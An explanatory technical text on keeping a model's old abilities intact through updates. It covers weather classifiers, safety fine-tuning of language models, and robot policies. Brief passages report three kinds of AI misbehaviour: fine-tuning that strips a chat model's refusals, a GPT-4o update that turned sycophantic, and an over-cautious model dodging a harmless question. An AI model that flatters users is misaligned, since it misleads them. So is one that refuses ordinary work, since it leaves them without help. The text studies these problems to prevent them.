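The guaranteed minimum accuracy can be far below the actual accuracy. With the share set at 5%, the guaranteed minimum was under 5%, but accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout. The guarantee also applies only to the training pictures, with no margin for sampling error. The method excludes batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal numbers using running averages, because later training changes those averages unpredictably.

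The next table gives the average accuracy over all five pairs after training, both when the network is given the pair a picture belongs to and when it has to choose among all ten labels. In this experiment, distillation means training the new model to imitate the old model's answers on the new pictures.

| Method | Digits, pair known | Digits, ten labels | CIFAR-10, pair known | CIFAR-10, ten labels |
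|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.3% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 15.6% |
| Distillation | 97.0% | 49.4% | 93.0% | 13.9% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 40.7% | 72.6% | 19.1% |
| All data together | 99.7% | 98.5% | 93.1% | 82.7% |

InterContiNet scored 19.1% on CIFAR-10 with ten labels. A network that knew only the last pair of classes would score about 20%, so InterContiNet almost completely failed to keep five tasks in one model. When the pair was known, distillation scored 20 points higher than InterContiNet on the same photographs, although it offers no guarantee. Wołczyk and colleagues see this as a strong reason to study methods that constrain a model's answers instead of its parameters.

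InterContiNet shrinks a box until it is safe, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest safe box they can find. They report that InterContiNet's boxes tend to collapse and that its learning rates ranged from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. When they trained a network on two pairs of digits, InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 seconds to compute the box. Their method took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds for the box, and training without protection took 16 seconds.

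### Separate parameters for each task

*Parameter isolation* gives each new task its own parameters and leaves those used by old tasks unchanged. A *progressive network* adds a new column of layers for each task. The new column can use activations from the old columns, but they are frozen and take no input from it, so training it can't affect the old outputs. An adapter attached to a frozen model gives the same protection if it is switched off for old tasks.

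This is the strongest guarantee, provided the program always identifies the task correctly. The old and new models then give identical answers on every old picture, so there are no negative flips and the DevSafety score is exactly zero. The engineers don't need examples of the old tasks.

The condition is reasonable when a user selects the task, for example by choosing a language, but not for the weather model, because a program that could identify the foggy pictures would already have solved the target task. The engineers would need a *router*, a component that chooses the parameters for each picture and can make mistakes. Suppose it sends 4% of snowy pictures to the fog adapter. If the old model classified 80% of those pictures correctly and the adapter classifies 30% correctly, accuracy on snow falls by 2 points, although no old parameter has changed.

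Without a router, the program can run both sets of parameters and choose the label with the highest score. The scores for "rainy" and "snowy" stay the same, but the new score for "foggy" can be higher, as in the CLIP example where the label for a rainy street changed to "foggy". With or without a router, the developer has to test the whole system on the protected tasks.

Giving each task its own parameters can also hurt performance on the new task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a separate small network for each of 20 rotated-digit tasks, each with a twentieth of the usual hidden units. This prevented forgetting, but average accuracy after five passes over the data was 67%, compared with 89% for GEM, which let all the tasks share one network.

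Progressive networks can reuse what the old columns learned, but they grow with every task. They had the best average accuracy in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment on digits with scrambled pixels, where each task had 60,000 training images. They learned less well from smaller training sets and ran out of memory on sequences of 20 bird and animal tasks. PackNet avoids this growth by reserving part of a fixed-size network for each task, but it can eventually run out of free parameters.

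### Averaging the old and new parameters

Engineers can also train a new model and then move it part of the way back towards the old one. Schumann and colleagues average each parameter:

w = α × w_old + (1 − α) × w_new

With α = 0 the result is the new model, and with α = 1 it is the old one. Engineers can choose α after training, so trying another value only requires averaging and testing again. The finished model runs as fast as before.

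Schumann and colleagues tested this on news articles, requests to a voice assistant and questions to a bank. The table compares their results with those of models retrained on all the data without using the old model. All figures are means over ten runs.

| Update | Text | Retrained: accuracy | Retrained: negative flips | Averaged: accuracy | Averaged: negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | Voice assistant | 83.4% | 3.3% | 83.4% | 1.4% |
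| | Banking | 86.2% | 3.0% | 85.5% | 0.8% |
| | News | 88.0% | 3.4% | 88.0% | 1.5% |
| New categories | Voice assistant | 83.9% | 3.2% | 83.2% | 1.4% |
| | Banking | 86.5% | 2.8% | 86.0% | 1.0% |
| | News | 87.9% | 3.5% | 87.6% | 3.6% |

On a test set of 4,000 voice requests, the first row corresponds to about 56 newly wrong answers instead of 132. Some of this improvement comes from starting with the old model's parameters, which gave a new model a negative flip rate of 2.8% before any averaging. Distillation and a penalty on changes to important parameters did almost as well, at 1.5% and 1.6%, but changing the strength of either requires retraining the model.

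Averaging works only if the two models are close enough. A model fine-tuned from the old one usually stays in the same low-loss region, so averages of the two also work well. The retrained models started from different parameters and ended up about three times as far from the old model, and their averages with it had high losses. Averaging can also hurt accuracy on new categories. The old model can't recognize them, so accuracy on them falls quickly to zero once its parameters dominate the average.

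Averaging several new models before mixing in the old one reduces the flips further. With four new models, the negative flip rate on the first voice-assistant update fell from 1.4% to 0.9%, and with 16 it fell to 0.7%. The finished model is no slower, but training takes four or 16 times as much computation.

None of this guarantees that accuracy on a particular protected task stays the same. A developer could measure every protected task on the validation set for several values of α and choose the smallest value at which they all pass. α = 1 always passes because it gives back the old model, but the smallest passing value may leave no gain on the target. The chosen model would still need a test on fresh examples.

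### Distillation from the old model

*Distillation* penalizes the new model during training when its outputs differ from the old model's on the same example. It needs only the old model's outputs, so unlike averaging, it works even if the new model has a completely different structure. But ordinary distillation also trains the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes.

Yan and colleagues developed *focal distillation*, which penalizes the new model for producing different outputs from the old one and gives more weight to examples that the old model got right. In their main experiment, the penalty had a weight of 6 on those examples and 1 on the rest. They trained the same image classifier twice on ImageNet and treated the first copy as the old model.

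| Training of the new model | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra training weight on the old model's correct answers | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |

Focal distillation removed more than three fifths of the negative flips but slightly raised the error rate. Imitating the old model only where it was right was much less effective, with a negative flip rate of 5.3%, so the new model apparently has to learn the old one's behaviour on the other examples too. When Yan and colleagues raised the weight on the old model's correct answers to 21, the negative flip rate rose to 6.9% and the error rate to 33.6%.

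The benefit was smaller when more had changed between versions. When the new model was larger than the old one, focal distillation reduced the negative flip rate from 4.9% to 2.9% and raised the error rate from 25.9% to about 26.4%. When the number of categories doubled from 500 to 1,000, the negative flip rate fell only from 8.1% to 7.1%. The new model could now mislabel old pictures with any of 500 new categories, and training it to imitate a model that had never used those categories could do little to prevent this.

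Averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks for each version, old and new, lowered the negative flip rate to 1.7% and the error rate to 26%. Yan and colleagues consider this impractical for large systems because every picture has to go through all 16 networks. Like weight averaging, distillation reduces negative flips overall, but the remaining ones could all involve pictures of snow.

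### How the methods compare

The guarantees below cover only the old tasks, and none of them ensures that the model improves on the target.

| Method | Guarantee | When it holds | Data from old tasks | Cost to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | No protected loss rises on the stored examples, to first order | Steps are small | Stored examples of every protected task | Slower progress, which can stop if tasks conflict |
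| A-GEM | The average stored loss doesn't rise, to first order | Steps are small and the random batch is representative | Stored examples from all protected tasks | Usually less than with GEM |
| Locally invariant domain | A floor on expected accuracy for every update in the region, at a stated confidence | Held-out examples represent the conditions of use | Held-out examples, needed before the update | Little room to learn, especially in deep networks |
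| InterContiNet | A floor on training accuracy | Parameters stay in their intervals and the network has no batch normalisation | Training data, needed only while learning the old task | Large in the CIFAR-10 experiments |
| Separate parameters | Identical old outputs | The program always identifies the task, and new labels don't compete with old ones | None | More memory, or less capacity per task |
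| Weight averaging | None | – | Old training data in the experiments, plus the old parameters | Lower accuracy on new categories if the old model's share is large |
| Distillation | None | – | Training examples and the old model's outputs on them | Usually a slightly higher error rate |

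## Language models and robot policies

A weather model picks one of six labels, so engineers can list its protected tasks and count its mistakes on each. A language model can write almost any text, and a robot policy, the model that controls a robot's movements, can act in countless ways. This makes it harder for engineers to decide which capabilities to protect and to measure whether an update has damaged them.

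A developer can protect only a sample of what a language model or robot policy can already do, such as the abilities tested by a few benchmarks and a collection of prompts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of forgetting in language models and robots, calls the full set of earlier abilities vast or even unbounded.

The scores are also noisier. Many requests have no single correct answer, so researchers use another model to judge the responses, and different judges give different results. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's answers before and after an update. One judge rated the old answer higher in 24% of cases, a second in 40% and a third in 56%. Robot trials take time, so researchers may run as few as five per task.

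A company that adapts someone else's model rarely has the original training data, so it has to write its own examples of the behaviour it wants to keep or find a method that needs none.

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can undo this. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) cite earlier work in which training on ten adversarial examples was enough to remove GPT-3.5's safeguards, and training on even harmless instruction data weakened them. A developer can list refusals as a protected task, but a model that refuses everything would pass that test, so answering harmless questions needs to be listed as a separate task. Zhu and colleagues give an example of an over-cautious model that avoids directly answering "What are the toughest questions in the world?"

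### FlipGuard

FlipGuard was an early attempt to stop negative flips while training a language model on human preferences. Zhu and colleagues added it to two common training methods, PPO and DPO. In PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the model generates responses and a separate *reward model* scores them. DPO has no reward model and learns directly from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected.

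FlipGuard adds a penalty for an example only if the old model did better on it. With PPO, the old model counts as better if the reward model scores its response higher than the new one by more than a small margin. With DPO, it counts as better if the preferred response was more likely under the old model than it is now. The penalty makes the better response more likely. Its weight is fixed at 0.005 or 0.01, so the method does not force the new model to stop doing worse on these examples, although the paper's title includes the words "constrained optimization".

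The researchers counted a negative flip whenever a judge preferred the old model's response. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, FlipGuard lowered the negative flip rate in all eight combinations of training method and data, but the rates still ranged from 16% to 31%. They also tested one set of models on six general benchmarks, including school mathematics.

| Training | Average of six benchmarks | Mathematics | Largest loss on any benchmark (points) |
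|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60.5% | 39.9% | – |
| PPO | 60.7% | 34.6% | 5.3 |
| PPO with FlipGuard | 62.4% | 39.0% | 0.8 |
| DPO | 58.6% | 5.5% | 34.4 |
| DPO with FlipGuard | 63.2% | 24.7% | 15.2 |

The model with the highest average lost more than a third of its accuracy in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues designed FlipGuard to reduce flips on the preference data, so this loss isn't a failure by their standard. But if each benchmark were a protected task, all four updates would fail.

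### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab replace FlipGuard's fixed penalty with a limit on how many examples may get worse. They start from a set of prompts, each with a stored safe response, which may be a refusal or a harmless answer. For prompt x_i and safe response y_i, the *degradation* is

Δ_i = log π_old(y_i | x_i) − log π_new(y_i | x_i)

where π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x. If the stored response becomes half as likely, the degradation is log 2, or about 0.69. If it becomes more likely, the degradation is negative.

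The developer chooses a threshold τ and a share α, and training must satisfy the *chance constraint*

(1/n) × Σ 1[Δ_i > τ] ≤ α

The bracket equals 1 when the degradation exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, τ was 0.1 and α was 5%, so at most 250 of the 5,000 stored responses could become more than about 10% less likely.

#### Why a good average isn't enough

Entesari and Fazlyab prove with a simple construction that average degradation can be low even when some prompts degrade badly. Suppose the average may be at most 0.1, and degradation above 1 on any single prompt is unacceptable. If 5% of the prompts degrade by 1.9 and the rest don't change, the average is 0.095, which is within the limit. But on those 5%, the safe response is only about 15% as likely as before.

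Gains on other prompts can hide even larger regressions in the average. If the loss rises by 1.9 on each of 5% of prompts and falls by 0.1 on each of the remaining 95%, the average change is zero. This model would satisfy a retention constraint like the one Li and colleagues used for weather, because that constraint limits only the average loss on each task.

The cap on bad cases has gaps too. It doesn't limit how much worse the permitted 5% become, and all of them could involve the same kind of dangerous request. It also allows the other 95% to get slightly worse, so a model can satisfy the cap while its average loss rises, which Definition 1 forbids. A developer who cares about several kinds of request would need a cap for each, but Entesari and Fazlyab use one cap for the whole safety set.

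#### The upper bound

Like the error rate, a count gives training no direction to follow, so the researchers replace each 0 or 1 with a quantity that rises gradually and is never smaller:

φ(Δ_i) = max(1 + β(Δ_i − τ), 0)

If the average of φ is at most α, the share of examples beyond the threshold can't exceed α. The parameter β sets the ramp's steepness. With the chosen values, β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the formula simplifies to 10 times the degradation, or zero if the response has become more likely. A degradation of 0.6 then counts as six violations, so one such example in every 120 is enough to reach the 5% limit.

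This makes the bound much stricter than the cap. The experiments limited the average degradation to at most 0.005, counting every improvement as zero so that an improvement on one prompt couldn't make up for a loss on another.

#### The corrected gradient step

Let g be the average of φ minus α, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0. At each step, the program checks whether the ordinary fine-tuning step would break this condition. If so, it makes the smallest change to the step that avoids the problem. The corrected direction is

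d = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L)/(∇g · ∇g))

where L is the loss on the new task. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1 divided by the step size, which means that the value of g predicted for the end of the step must be zero or less.

In the earlier example of interference, the gradients are (1, 0) for the new task and (−0.5, 1) for the constraint. With a step size of 0.01, the ordinary step would raise g by 0.005. If g is −0.01, the step keeps g below zero, so the program doesn't change it. If g is −0.002, the step would raise g to 0.003, so the program sets λ to 0.24 and moves in the direction (−0.88, −0.24). Then g rises by only 0.002, to zero, and the loss on the new task falls by 0.0088 instead of 0.01.

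Unlike GEM, this method allows a small rise in the protected loss while there is room for it, and it corrects accumulated drift because it always measures degradation against the old model.

The guarantee that g stays at or below zero requires very small steps and exact values of g and its gradient. In the experiments, the program estimated both values from ten safety examples at a time. If 5% of examples are beyond the threshold, a batch of ten contains none of them about 60% of the time, and the program may then leave the step uncorrected. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to g, which makes violations less likely but doesn't restore the guarantee. They also trained with AdamW, whose rescaling can change the corrected direction.

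#### Results

The researchers used three open models, Qwen 3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They first trained each on the 5,000 safe responses to produce the old model. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from a new task and half harmful requests with answers that complied. The new task was judging whether a text was positive or negative, sorting news by topic, or solving school mathematics problems. They compared their method with plain fine-tuning and seven published defences.

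To measure harm, they gave each model 700 new harmful prompts, and another model flagged the responses it classified as harmful. The table gives the share of flagged responses and the accuracy on 200 problems when the new task was mathematics. Results for the fine-tuned models are averages over three runs. SafeGrad corrects conflicting gradients during fine-tuning, while SafeLoRA adjusts the trained parameters afterwards.

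| Model | Qwen 4B: harmful | Correct | Qwen 9B: harmful | Correct | Llama 8B: harmful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 43.0% | 28.0% | 43.4% | 38.0% | 55.3% | 18.5% |
| Old model | 35.0% | 17.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 78.6% | 17.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 30.0% | 89.4% | 35.5% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% | 61.3% | 31.7% | 82.4% | 35.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% | 50.1% | 25.8% | 77.8% | 17.3% |
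| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% | 54.8% | 32.5% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

The chance constraint kept harm within about 1 point of the old model's level on average, and the models still learned some mathematics. But the smaller Qwen solved only 27% of the problems, compared with 63% after plain fine-tuning. The larger one did slightly better than with plain fine-tuning, though another defence, Booster, reached 60% accuracy with a harmful share of 62%. On the two classification tasks, accuracy was at most about 5 points lower than with plain fine-tuning, and harm stayed at or slightly below the old level. Each training step took about twice as long.

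These averages don't guarantee that every run would pass a strict test. For the smaller Qwen on mathematics, the harmful share had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so at least one of the three runs must have reached about 39%, compared with 35% for the old model. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, the average was 38.6% and the runs varied by about half a point, so all three ended above the old level.

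The choice of old model matters even more. The safety training had made the larger Qwen and Llama more harmful by this measure. After that training, Llama's responses to nearly four in five harmful prompts were flagged, so a method that preserves its behaviour from that point preserves harmful behaviour.

Entesari and Fazlyab also tested safer models, which they had trained with a defence called Antibody. Training these models under the same constraint still raised the share of harmful responses by 12 to 22 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and task. They suggest that the probability of the stored responses doesn't capture all of the extra safety, and that the threshold may have been too loose for these models. Either way, limiting the loss on stored responses can fail to preserve what the model writes when prompted. They propose scoring the model's own responses during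 training instead, but haven't tested this.

### Robots without their old demonstrations

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Engineers usually teach it a new task by fine-tuning it on recorded demonstrations. *SAMBAR* (Shrivastava, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot whose owner wants to teach it something new but doesn't have the demonstrations used to teach its existing skills.

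Without old examples, nobody can compute a retention constraint, so SAMBAR constrains the parameters instead. It estimates how important each parameter is to a task by averaging its squared gradient over that task's data. The robot's maker has to compute these importance values for the original tasks and supply them with the robot, but they take far less storage than the demonstrations.

For each parameter, the program computes an *anchor*, a weighted average of its old and current values:

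anchor = (new importance × current value + old importance × old value)/(new importance + old importance)

Suppose a parameter has moved from 0.5 to 0.7. If it is nine times as important to the old tasks as to the new one, its anchor is 0.52. If it is nine times as important to the new task as to the old ones, its anchor is 0.68.

An ordinary penalty and a Lagrange multiplier both pull the parameter towards its anchor. The penalty's pull is proportional to the gap between the parameter and the anchor, while the multiplier grows at every step by ρ times the gap, where ρ is 0.02. If the gap stays at 0.18, the penalty's pull stays at 0.0036, but the multiplier grows by that amount at every step and would reach 3.6 after 1,000 steps. With a gap of 0.02, the multiplier would reach only 0.4.

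The importance weights therefore affect how fast the pull grows, but not the value it pulls a parameter toward. A parameter with any importance to the old tasks meets its constraint exactly only when it returns to its old value. If training continued until every parameter did so, the robot would lose most or all of what it had just learned, so the method relies on stopping before then. Shrivastava and colleagues trained for up to 20,000 steps per task and reported the best checkpoint of each method.

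#### Simulation and hardware

In simulation, Shrivastava and colleagues began with a policy that could perform 32 tasks and succeeded in 93.9% of trials. They taught it three more in sequence: putting a pot on a stove, putting a bowl in a drawer and putting a bottle on a rack. The table shows success rates after the third task, with 50 trials for each new task.

| Method | 32 original tasks (average) | Pot | Bowl | Bottle |
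|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.9% | 0% | 60% | 84% |
| Fixed penalty weighted by importance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 0% | 36% | 90% |
| SAMBAR without importance weights | 89.8% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| SAMBAR | 88.2% | 84% | 70% | 82% |
| Replay of old demonstrations | 95.4% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

Among the policies trained without old demonstrations, only the one trained with SAMBAR could still put the pot on the stove. Using the multiplier alone preserved the original tasks but allowed almost no learning, while using the importance weights with a fixed penalty allowed learning but did not preserve the original tasks. Replay did better than SAMBAR on every measure, so a developer who has the old demonstrations should probably use them.

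SAMBAR still lost 5.7 points on the original tasks. Shrivastava and colleagues report only the average for these 32 tasks, so the result doesn't show which skills SAMBAR retained. The robot could have become slightly worse at every task or completely forgotten almost two of them.

In the hardware test, a robot arm with four original skills, such as putting an eraser in a mug, learned two more. Afterwards it succeeded in all five trials of each original skill and in four of five trials of each new one. An arm trained with the fixed penalty also kept all four original skills, but succeeded in only two of five trials of the second new skill. Five successes out of five are weak evidence, as are the five runs behind each retention ratio.

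#### Retention together with safety limits

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines a requirement much closer to model developmental safety. For every earlier task, the robot's expected reward must be no more than a tolerance ε below what it was when the robot finished learning that task. The robot must also stay within limits on unsafe behaviour, on both the old tasks and the new one. These limits are absolute, so a robot that already exceeded them fails even if its behaviour gets no worse.

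None of the methods Coursey and colleagues tested enforces the retention condition directly. Their own method, Safe EWC, subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward and discourages changes to parameters that mattered earlier. On a simulated running robot that loses and regains its legs, Safe EWC reduced forgetting and cut unsafe behaviour by about 95% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it received about a fifth less reward. A simulated arm that had to work without tipping over a coffee mug completed 14% of its tasks with Safe EWC, compared with 89% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that existing methods generally fail to keep robots both safe and able to do their old tasks.

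### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

A developer can also choose a training method that tends to cause less forgetting. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce responses that someone else supplied. In reinforcement learning, it learns from responses it has just written, which is called *on-policy* training.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks, as well as on a mathematics benchmark and two sets of safety prompts. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the target task but reduced it on the others. Reinforcement learning produced similar or larger gains in most cases, without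 a noticeable average loss on the other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, so a poorly chosen learning rate for supervised fine-tuning can't easily explain the difference.

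#### Staying close to the old model

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far training moves the model's responses. They measure this with the *KL divergence* on the new task's prompts:

KL = Σ old probability × log(old probability/new probability)

The sum covers all possible responses. Suppose a question has two correct phrasings, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The old model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct phrasings might change these to 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01, with a KL divergence of 0.14. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that all use phrasing B might change them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, with a KL divergence of 3.5. Both new models are right 99% of the time, but the second has changed far more than the task required.

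This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. For the image experiment, the researchers also constructed training labels that solved the new task with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the responses the model learns, not from the algorithm. A developer without old data can measure the divergence using only prompts from the new task.

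Chen and colleagues also trace reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning on correct responses from the original model still caused substantial forgetting, but collecting new responses from the current model at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it. In a simulation that represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves, the advantage depended on the model. A model that could form two peaks kept its old peak almost intact under the reinforcement learning objective. A model with only one peak lost slightly more of its overlap with the old curve under the reinforcement learning objective (0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1) than under the supervised one (0.64).

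Two newer papers are consistent with this picture, but on narrower evidence. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting, because the model also learns their style, which can shift its other answers. The theory covers only one-word answers. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible forgetting in several reasoning models after reinforcement learning, but it measured only their ability to follow instructions.

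Averaging the parameters of the old and new models reduced negative flips in text classifiers, but it has worked less consistently here. Harmon and colleagues were surprised to find that it didn't reduce forgetting in the language models they tested.

#### A smaller average loss

None of these studies makes keeping each capability a condition of training. Chen and colleagues measure forgetting as the average drop across all the tasks they didn't train on, so, as with backward transfer, gains on other tasks can hide a loss on refusals. The KL divergence has a similar weakness because it predicts how much a model forgets overall, not which ability it loses.

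Reinforcement learning has also clearly damaged existing abilities in some cases. PPO lowered the mathematics score of Zhu and colleagues' model by 5.3 points while its average rose. The robot that Shrivastava and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning completely lost the ability to put the pot on the stove, although a short supervised warm-up before each new task may have contributed. A reward can even favour the loss of a protected behaviour, as user ratings probably did when OpenAI's GPT-4o update became sycophantic.

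## Release decisions over repeated updates

Whatever the training method, someone has to decide whether the new model should replace the old one. That person often faces pressure to ship a visible improvement, so it helps to settle most of the decision before training starts.

### The order of the decision

The developer first names the reference model and keeps a working copy of it, because saved scores are useless once the test images change. The developer then lists the protected tasks, sets a tolerance for each, and decides the smallest gain on the target task that would justify an update. Without a minimum gain, the developer could release a model that does nothing new. The developer also chooses the test set, the calculation and the number of attempts.

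The engineers then train, pick one candidate on the validation set and test it on held-out pictures. For each protected task, the test gives a plausible range for the true loss. If the tolerance on snow is 1 point, the result could look like any of these:

| Plausible loss on snow (points) | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.6 | Any loss is within the tolerance | Pass |
| 0.0 to 1.8 | The test can't tell | Collect more snowy pictures |
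| 1.3 to 3.1 | The loss is too large | Retrain or reject |

The developer releases the model only if every protected task passes and the target has improved by the planned amount. An inconclusive result isn't a pass, but the model may be fine, so retraining it may waste effort. The developer should plan for a second batch of pictures in advance, because collecting more after a near miss gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

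The developer also needs to be able to restore the previous model after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A carmaker can keep the old model ready to run and decide beforehand which reports from the road would make it switch back.

### When an update fails

If the new model has become worse at snow, the engineers can start by measuring its cross-entropy loss on the snowy pictures they used in training. If that loss is no higher than the old model's but the loss on held-out pictures has risen, the model has probably memorised some of the training pictures. Adding more snowy pictures should help, but it may also reduce the gain on the target, as Li and colleagues found with fog.

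If cross-entropy has risen even on the training pictures, the model hasn't met the retention constraint, and more pictures won't fix that. The engineers can raise the penalty, train for longer, or add capacity, such as task-dependent heads.

Sometimes neither more data nor more capacity is enough to add a new capability while keeping an old one. Suppose 100 pictures of a murky sky look alike, but 60 show overcast weather and 40 show fog. The old model labels them all "overcast". A model that labels them all "foggy" gains 40 correct answers on fog and loses 60 on overcast skies. No model can separate the two groups, because the pictures don't contain the necessary information. The engineers could add a humidity sensor. They could also introduce a label such as "possible fog", but then they would have to redefine the protected task for overcast skies.

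Engineers can rarely prove that a requirement is infeasible, since training may have missed a model that meets it. A Lagrange multiplier that keeps growing while the violation remains is a warning sign of infeasibility.

#### Keeping the old model for some cases

The engineers can also run both models and use the new one only where it is needed. For example, the old weather model often labels fog as overcast. The program could keep the old model's label except when that label is "overcast" and the new model's is "foggy", in which case it would use "foggy". This rule can't lose any correct answers on snow, rain, clear weather or partly cloudy skies, because it changes only "overcast" labels, which were already wrong on those pictures. Only accuracy on overcast skies can fall, so the engineers can concentrate their testing there.

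The rule won't correct the mistake when the old model labels a foggy picture "clear". It also requires the car to run two models on at least some pictures, and a developer who solves every failed update this way will have to maintain a growing collection of old models.

#### Accepting the loss or keeping the old version

A wider tolerance is reasonable if the first one was stricter than the application requires. But developers tend to discover this when a model is almost ready to ship, so someone other than the engineers who trained it should approve the change. The written reason should state the upper limit on the loss and who will bear it. For example, others can check the claim that "a loss of up to 1.8 points on snow is acceptable because the car also slows down when its wheels slip."

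The remaining option is to make no update, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the trivially safe choice. However, the cars will go on mistaking fog for cloud, and the developer has to consider those errors too.

### Ten updates in a row

If each new version becomes the reference for the next, ten updates with a tolerance of 0.5 points can lower accuracy on snow by 5 points without failing a test. Always using the original model as the reference prevents this, but it allows a later version to lose all the improvements made since.

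The next table compares four release rules for an original model with 80% accuracy on snow. In the second column, every update loses as much accuracy as the rule allows. In the third, the first update gains 6 points and the other nine lose as much as the rule allows.

| Reference for each update | Accuracy after ten updates, no gain | Accuracy after ten updates, early gain |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 75.0% | 81.5% |
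| Original version | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Both | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Best version so far | 79.5% | 85.5% |

The last rule preserves the most, but the best measured score is probably partly due to luck, so the required score will be slightly too high. A single model also may not be able to match the best results on every task. It is more practical to compare each update with both the original and the previous version, and to raise the minimum set by the original once customers or validation evidence depend on a gain.

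The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, recommends a similar double comparison. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) advises makers to test a modified device against both the original and the last modified version, and to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes.

US law also limits which version of a device can serve as the reference. A maker can often bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the earlier device has been changed under an FDA-authorised plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission.

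Dividing one total tolerance among the updates is less practical. If ten updates shared 0.5 points equally, each would get 0.05 points. By the earlier formula, a test that precise would need about 750,000 snowy pictures if 2.2% of the answers flipped. Testing the total loss against the original with a tolerance of 0.5 points would take about 7,500. This second number grows as the new version becomes less like the original, because more answers flip. If 10% flipped, the test would need about 34,000 pictures.

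#### A growing list

Once the fog update passes, fog normally becomes a protected task too, so each successful update can add a condition that the next one has to meet. With the certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the parameters have to stay where the regions for all earlier tasks overlap, and that overlap can shrink as tasks are added.

Suppose a parameter may lie between 0.4 and 0.6 without harming performance on snow. Training on rain moves it to 0.58, and the safe interval for rain runs from 0.52 to 0.8, so the overlap is 0.52 to 0.6. Training on fog then moves the parameter to 0.59, and the safe interval for fog runs from 0.57 to 0.7, which leaves 0.57 to 0.6. After three tasks, the safe range is less than a sixth of its original width. The developer can recover some of that range by computing a new region for all the tasks together, but this requires data from the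 old tasks.

Retention constraints also become stricter when a protected task improves and the better model becomes the reference, although they don't confine each parameter to an interval. Nobody has measured how quickly the constraints tighten over a long series of updates. Li and colleagues ran only two updates, which is too few to show it.

Developers can shorten the list by removing tasks that no longer matter, such as recognising a road sign that a country has abolished. They should do this before training, because removing a task afterwards is the easiest way to pass an update that failed on it.

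### The case against strict retention

A strict rule can block an update that helps far more than it harms. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 10,000 foggy scenes and 90,000 snowy ones in a year. An update raises accuracy on fog by 30 points and lowers it on snow by 0.2 points, so the cars label 3,000 more foggy scenes correctly and 180 fewer snowy ones. Rejecting the update makes sense only if a mistake on snow is more than about 17 times as harmful as a mistake on fog. If the engineers delay the release to eliminate the 0.2-point loss on snow, the cars will mislabel an average of 250 more foggy scenes per month of delay.

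Strict retention can also preserve wrong or outdated behaviour. Definition 1 measures loss against the labels, so it doesn't protect the old model's mistakes as long as the labels are correct. But labels can become outdated. When an election changes the president, a language model has to change its answer, and a test that still uses the old answer would mark the new one wrong. Other labels are wrong from the start, such as user ratings that reward flattery.

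Methods that copy the old model's behaviour carry an even greater risk. For example, the chance constraint preserved Llama's harmful responses. In such cases, the developer should correct the labels, choose a better reference or remove the task from the list. Granting an exception for one update would leave the faulty test in place for the next.

The calculation about fog and snow treats the two kinds of mistake as interchangeable, but they may affect different people. A driver in a snowy valley gains nothing from better recognition of fog on the coast. People also adapt to what a system does well. A nurse who knows that a monitor reliably detects a problem may check for it less often, so a new failure could do more harm than an old one that staff already work around.

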